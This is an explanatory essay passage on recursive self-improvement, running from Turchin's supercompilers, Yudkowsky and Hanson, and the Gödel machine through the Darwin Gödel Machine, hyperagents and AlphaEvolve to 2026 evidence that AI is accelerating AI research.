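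The new rules could come from a program instead of a person. Turchin separated a small, trusted core from a strategy that could change freely without making the output wrong. A program could therefore try many strategies, measure the speed of the programs they produce, and keep the best. This is an inference from his design, not something he proposed in 1986, when he expected people to develop the strategy. Such a system could improve its own methods, and its progress would depend on how well it searched for new strategies.

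### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky returned to self-optimizing compilers in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He compared them to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the payments. The man has used some of his earnings to increase his earnings, but only once, so his total earnings after t years are 100,500t dollars instead of 100,000t. If he reinvested the payments, his wealth would grow exponentially.

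Yudkowsky proposed telling these cases apart by asking whether a sudden gift of $10,000 would make the man's earning power keep rising. It would for someone who always invests half of what he finds, but not for the man with one bond. The same test works for a supercompiler, though Yudkowsky did not apply it to one. On a computer ten times as fast, a supercompiler would output the same program ten times sooner.

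His example of a strong loop was deliberately unrealistic. Let y be the total time that chip designers have spent on research, and let R(y) be the speed of the chips they can then make. For human designers, research time passes at the same rate as calendar time t. If the designers were themselves programs running on their latest chips, their research time would pass faster as the chips improved:

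dy/dt = R(y)

If R(y) = eʸ, the solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at the finite time C. As a rough illustration, suppose chip speed doubles after every 18 months of research. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9, the third 4.5, and so on, so all the doublings take a total of no more than 36 months. Yudkowsky noted that physical limits would intervene. If R stops rising, y stops accelerating.

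The economist Robin Hanson replied that "recursive" could mean two things. If it meant accelerating growth, it was an open question whether a given system was recursive. If it meant a loop in which each factor encourages the next, growth need not accelerate. Hanson also said that Yudkowsky's model omitted things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

Yudkowsky used "recursion" to mean replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). He accepted that such a loop can remain stuck for a very long time if F is flat or bounded, and wrote that this was why self-optimizing compilers do not take off. He and Hanson therefore agreed about compilers but disagreed about whether an AI that could redesign itself would be different, which the compiler example cannot settle.

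Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, used rules of thumb for tasks such as designing fleets for a war game. Some of these rules could propose new rules or alter existing ones, including themselves. By Yudkowsky's account, Lenat had to help by weeding out poor rules, and the improvements eventually stopped. Being able to rewrite its own rules was not enough to keep Eurisko improving, because it had no good way of finding better ones.

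According to a later summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky also predicted that a process good at developing other processes would either come to a halt or explode when turned on itself, and that steady progress on a human scale was extremely unlikely.

### Proof before change

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an initial program, a formal description of its own code and circumstances, and a measure of success that accounts for future rewards and computing time. Part of the program searches for proofs. If it proves that making a certain change now leads to better expected results than continuing to search, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof search itself.

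Schmidhuber proved that such a change is the best available, even compared with waiting for a better one. The machine's proof has to cover the option of waiting, so the machine does not give up a good later option for a small immediate gain. His result holds only relative to the machine's formal description and measure of success. Some useful changes may have no proof because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Schmidhuber replied that people could not do much about those changes either.

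A supercompiler and a Gödel machine both rely on proof, but they need to prove different things. A supercompiler has to ensure that the new program gives the same answers as the original, which it can do step by step because driving follows the original computation. It does not have to prove that the new program is faster, and sometimes it isn't. A Gödel machine may change its answers, but it must prove in advance that the change will be an improvement. That is usually much harder because it requires a prediction about everything the machine will do later. This comparison is an inference from the two designs.

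Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example of the difficulty in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. An extra tool for running tests would seem to help a programming assistant, but it may only confuse the language model using it if the tool suits a different setup. No one can prove whether the tool will help, but it is easy to try. People also improve software by trying changes out, which is a reasonable answer to Schmidhuber's remark about what people could not do.

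### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with tests. It works on coding agents, which consist of a language model and a Python program that gives the model tools and instructions. The model stays the same, and the agents rewrite the Python program. Starting with a single simple agent, the system repeats these steps:

1. Select a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes selection more likely, and having many working descendants makes it less likely.
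2. Use the logs of the parent's coding tests to propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks, starting with a small set that checks whether it can still edit code.
5. Add the agent to the archive if it can, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The last step matters because a feature that is no use today may make a better one possible later.

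After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gained better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a kind of peer review for their own solutions.

Two variants of the system help explain the gains. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never worked on their successors. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version. Both did worse than the full system. The first result matters more because it indicates that improved agents were also better at making improvements, an ability that a self-applied supercompiler never gains.

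Each new agent is meant to behave differently from its parent, so the next round starts with a different function and can produce something new. But the system gives up a supercompiler's guarantee that the program's behavior is preserved, and a change that raises the benchmark score may do harm on other tasks. In 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Notes* that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that pass the SWE-bench tests.

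Zhang and colleagues also chose the benchmarks, and the agents could not alter the language model, the archive or the rule for selecting parents. The system measures self-improvement by coding ability, on the assumption that an agent better at coding is also better at rewriting its own code. That assumption is reasonable for coding but would not hold for a skill such as writing poetry, which would not help an agent change its program.

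### An editable improver

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this last restriction. In this system, one part of an agent performs the task and another proposes improvements. Both parts belong to the same program, and the second can rewrite both itself and the first.

"Hyperagents" considers adding a separate system to improve the improver, but that system would need its own improver, and so on without end. Turchin had welcomed such a series and hoped that the same program could serve at every level. Hyperagents instead combine all the levels in one program that can edit any part of itself. The comparison with Turchin is an inference, but the choice between adding a level and making the existing levels editable is real.

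Hyperagents gained about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system designed specifically for coding. They also improved at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for training robots, where the older system did poorly unless someone adapted it. Some of their changes were to the improvement process itself, such as adding a persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

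The best evidence that these changes were useful comes from moving agents to a new field. Agents developed on paper reviews and robot tasks then generated better agents for grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. When the researchers transferred the two parts separately, the part that makes improvements accounted for nearly all the benefit. They also found that improvements from one setting could build on those from another.

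This is much closer to Turchin's stairway than a supercompiler that processes its own text is, because a better improver makes later improvements easier. But Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and scoring were fixed, and so was the selection of parents in the main experiments. An agent that improves only the program around a fixed model may eventually run out of better ways to use that model.

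Other successors change different parts of the method. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own score. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it could imitate the original Gödel machine under certain assumptions, given perfect knowledge of the descendants' performance. In practice, it has to estimate that performance from the descendants already tested. Group-Evolving Agents combine the experience of two parents, and Live-SWE-Agent makes new tools for itself while working on a problem.

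### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves other programs instead of itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system in which a language model changes some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the results. The evaluator is an ordinary program, usually written by the user, so AlphaEvolve suits problems whose solutions a program can check.

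A supercompiler starts from a program and preserves its function, whereas AlphaEvolve starts from a goal and may replace the method completely. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to calculations on encrypted data, the user supplies instructions, an initial program and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve keeps only correct programs that score highly. Whether those programs are proved correct depends on the evaluator, since test cases may miss an error.

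Setting the goal can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid mathematical results. They recognized many requirements only after seeing unsuitable solutions. Klimov named the lack of a description of the user's goal as the most important obstacle to automatic supercompilation. AlphaEvolve has not removed this obstacle, but it lets people approach the goal by trial and error.

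Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve on the software behind its own models. It reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened their training by 1 percent. Gemini models supply AlphaEvolve's changes, so AI is speeding up the production of AI in a small loop. But the routine is only a small part of the work, and a shorter training run can help make a model better at finding the next improvement only if Google DeepMind uses the time saved for more training or more experiments.

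The method does not depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

The systems differ mainly in what they may change and how they check it:

| System | What it changes | Check on each change | Who sets the goal | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supercompiler applied to itself | the speed of its own program | each step preserves the function | its developers | no practical gain so far |
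| Gödel machine | any part of itself | proof of benefit | its designer | none, as it is a theoretical design |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | an agent's code, but not its model | coding benchmarks | the researchers | 20.0 to 50.0% on SWE-bench |
| hyperagents | the same, and the method of improvement | benchmarks in several fields | the researchers | similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, with gains in other fields |
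| AlphaEvolve | the user's program | the user's evaluator | the user | 23% on one routine, 1% on Gemini's training time |

### An algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026 a language model created an algorithm in a stronger sense than Turchin's supercompiler had. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Precisely, the hypothesis stated that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in less than about 2^(cn) steps. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, and it also counts the solutions.

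A comparison with the linear bound shows how much this differs from ordinary program transformation. A program that tries every choice of values for n variables needs about 2ⁿ steps. If a transformer made it a million times faster, it could handle only 20 more variables in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The new algorithm changes the rate at which the work grows. (This is a result about very large problems, and it does not imply that the algorithm is faster on small ones.)

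The bound on supercompilation still holds because it concerns a fixed set of operations that shorten a given computation, while the model was free to use any mathematics it could find. The model produced the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, generating 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a proof in the Lean language lets a computer check the result.

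This division of labour resembles Turchin's separation of strategy and core. The model can search in ways nobody has proved reliable, because Lean's small proof checker will reject a faulty proof. This comparison is an inference, and Turchin expected both parts to belong to a supercompiler.

Finding this algorithm was not self-improvement, because the discovery did not change the model or make it better at finding the next algorithm.

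### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their models to help develop new models. Each round of this loop involves a new training run, which is supposed to produce a more capable model than the one before. Neither assumption of the argument about self-optimization applies here, so the argument can't be used to predict whether the loop will stop after one round or continue. That depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how hard the next improvement is to find.

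One recent measure of progress is perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely possibilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures for its models before their final stages of training, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity:

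| Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 |
| since February 2026 | 0.156 |

The second rate is about seven times the first. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by 2 percent a year and now falls by 14 percent.

The timing is consistent with AI having begun to accelerate research, but there are other explanations. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models. When it solved this problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power could have taken effect at once. In that case, the steep line would reflect catching up and would not last.

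The data are also limited to 13 models, and OpenAI's test set is small, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He doubts that the bend is a measurement artifact but does not rule it out. Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. He stresses that the measure omits reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

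METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence about the cause. Its investigators, who had access to confidential information, concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The investigators attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

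Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers to double the overall pace. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the confidential version. Her reasoning can be followed with round numbers:

- Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If each had contributed half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.
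- Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much work.
- New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the amount of work has to keep rising.

Cotra estimated 4 to 9 times as much work after allowing for uncertainty in the first two steps, and perhaps 10 times after including the third. Anthropic's staff estimated informally that the models made them about 12 times as productive. Thomas Kwa had argued in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's contributors, citing the company's report of an eightfold rise in the code they merged each day. These estimates use different evidence and measure somewhat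 different things, but all imply a substantial effect.

When a tenfold gain in researchers' work only doubles overall progress, the gain is diluted in the same way as the gain from AlphaEvolve's faster routine. The loop can still be strong, because a doubling that leads to further doublings would soon matter a great deal. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

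In the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI systems capable of recursive self-improvement did not yet exist, as Der Spiegel (2026) reported. By November, the company had stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra thought it had already met it. The acceleration measured so far matches neither of the outcomes that Yudkowsky predicted in 2008, but this does not refute him, because people still do part of the research and so the self-improvement loop has not yet closed.

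Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages. More capable AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speedup, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson therefore now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating even if computing power stayed fixed.
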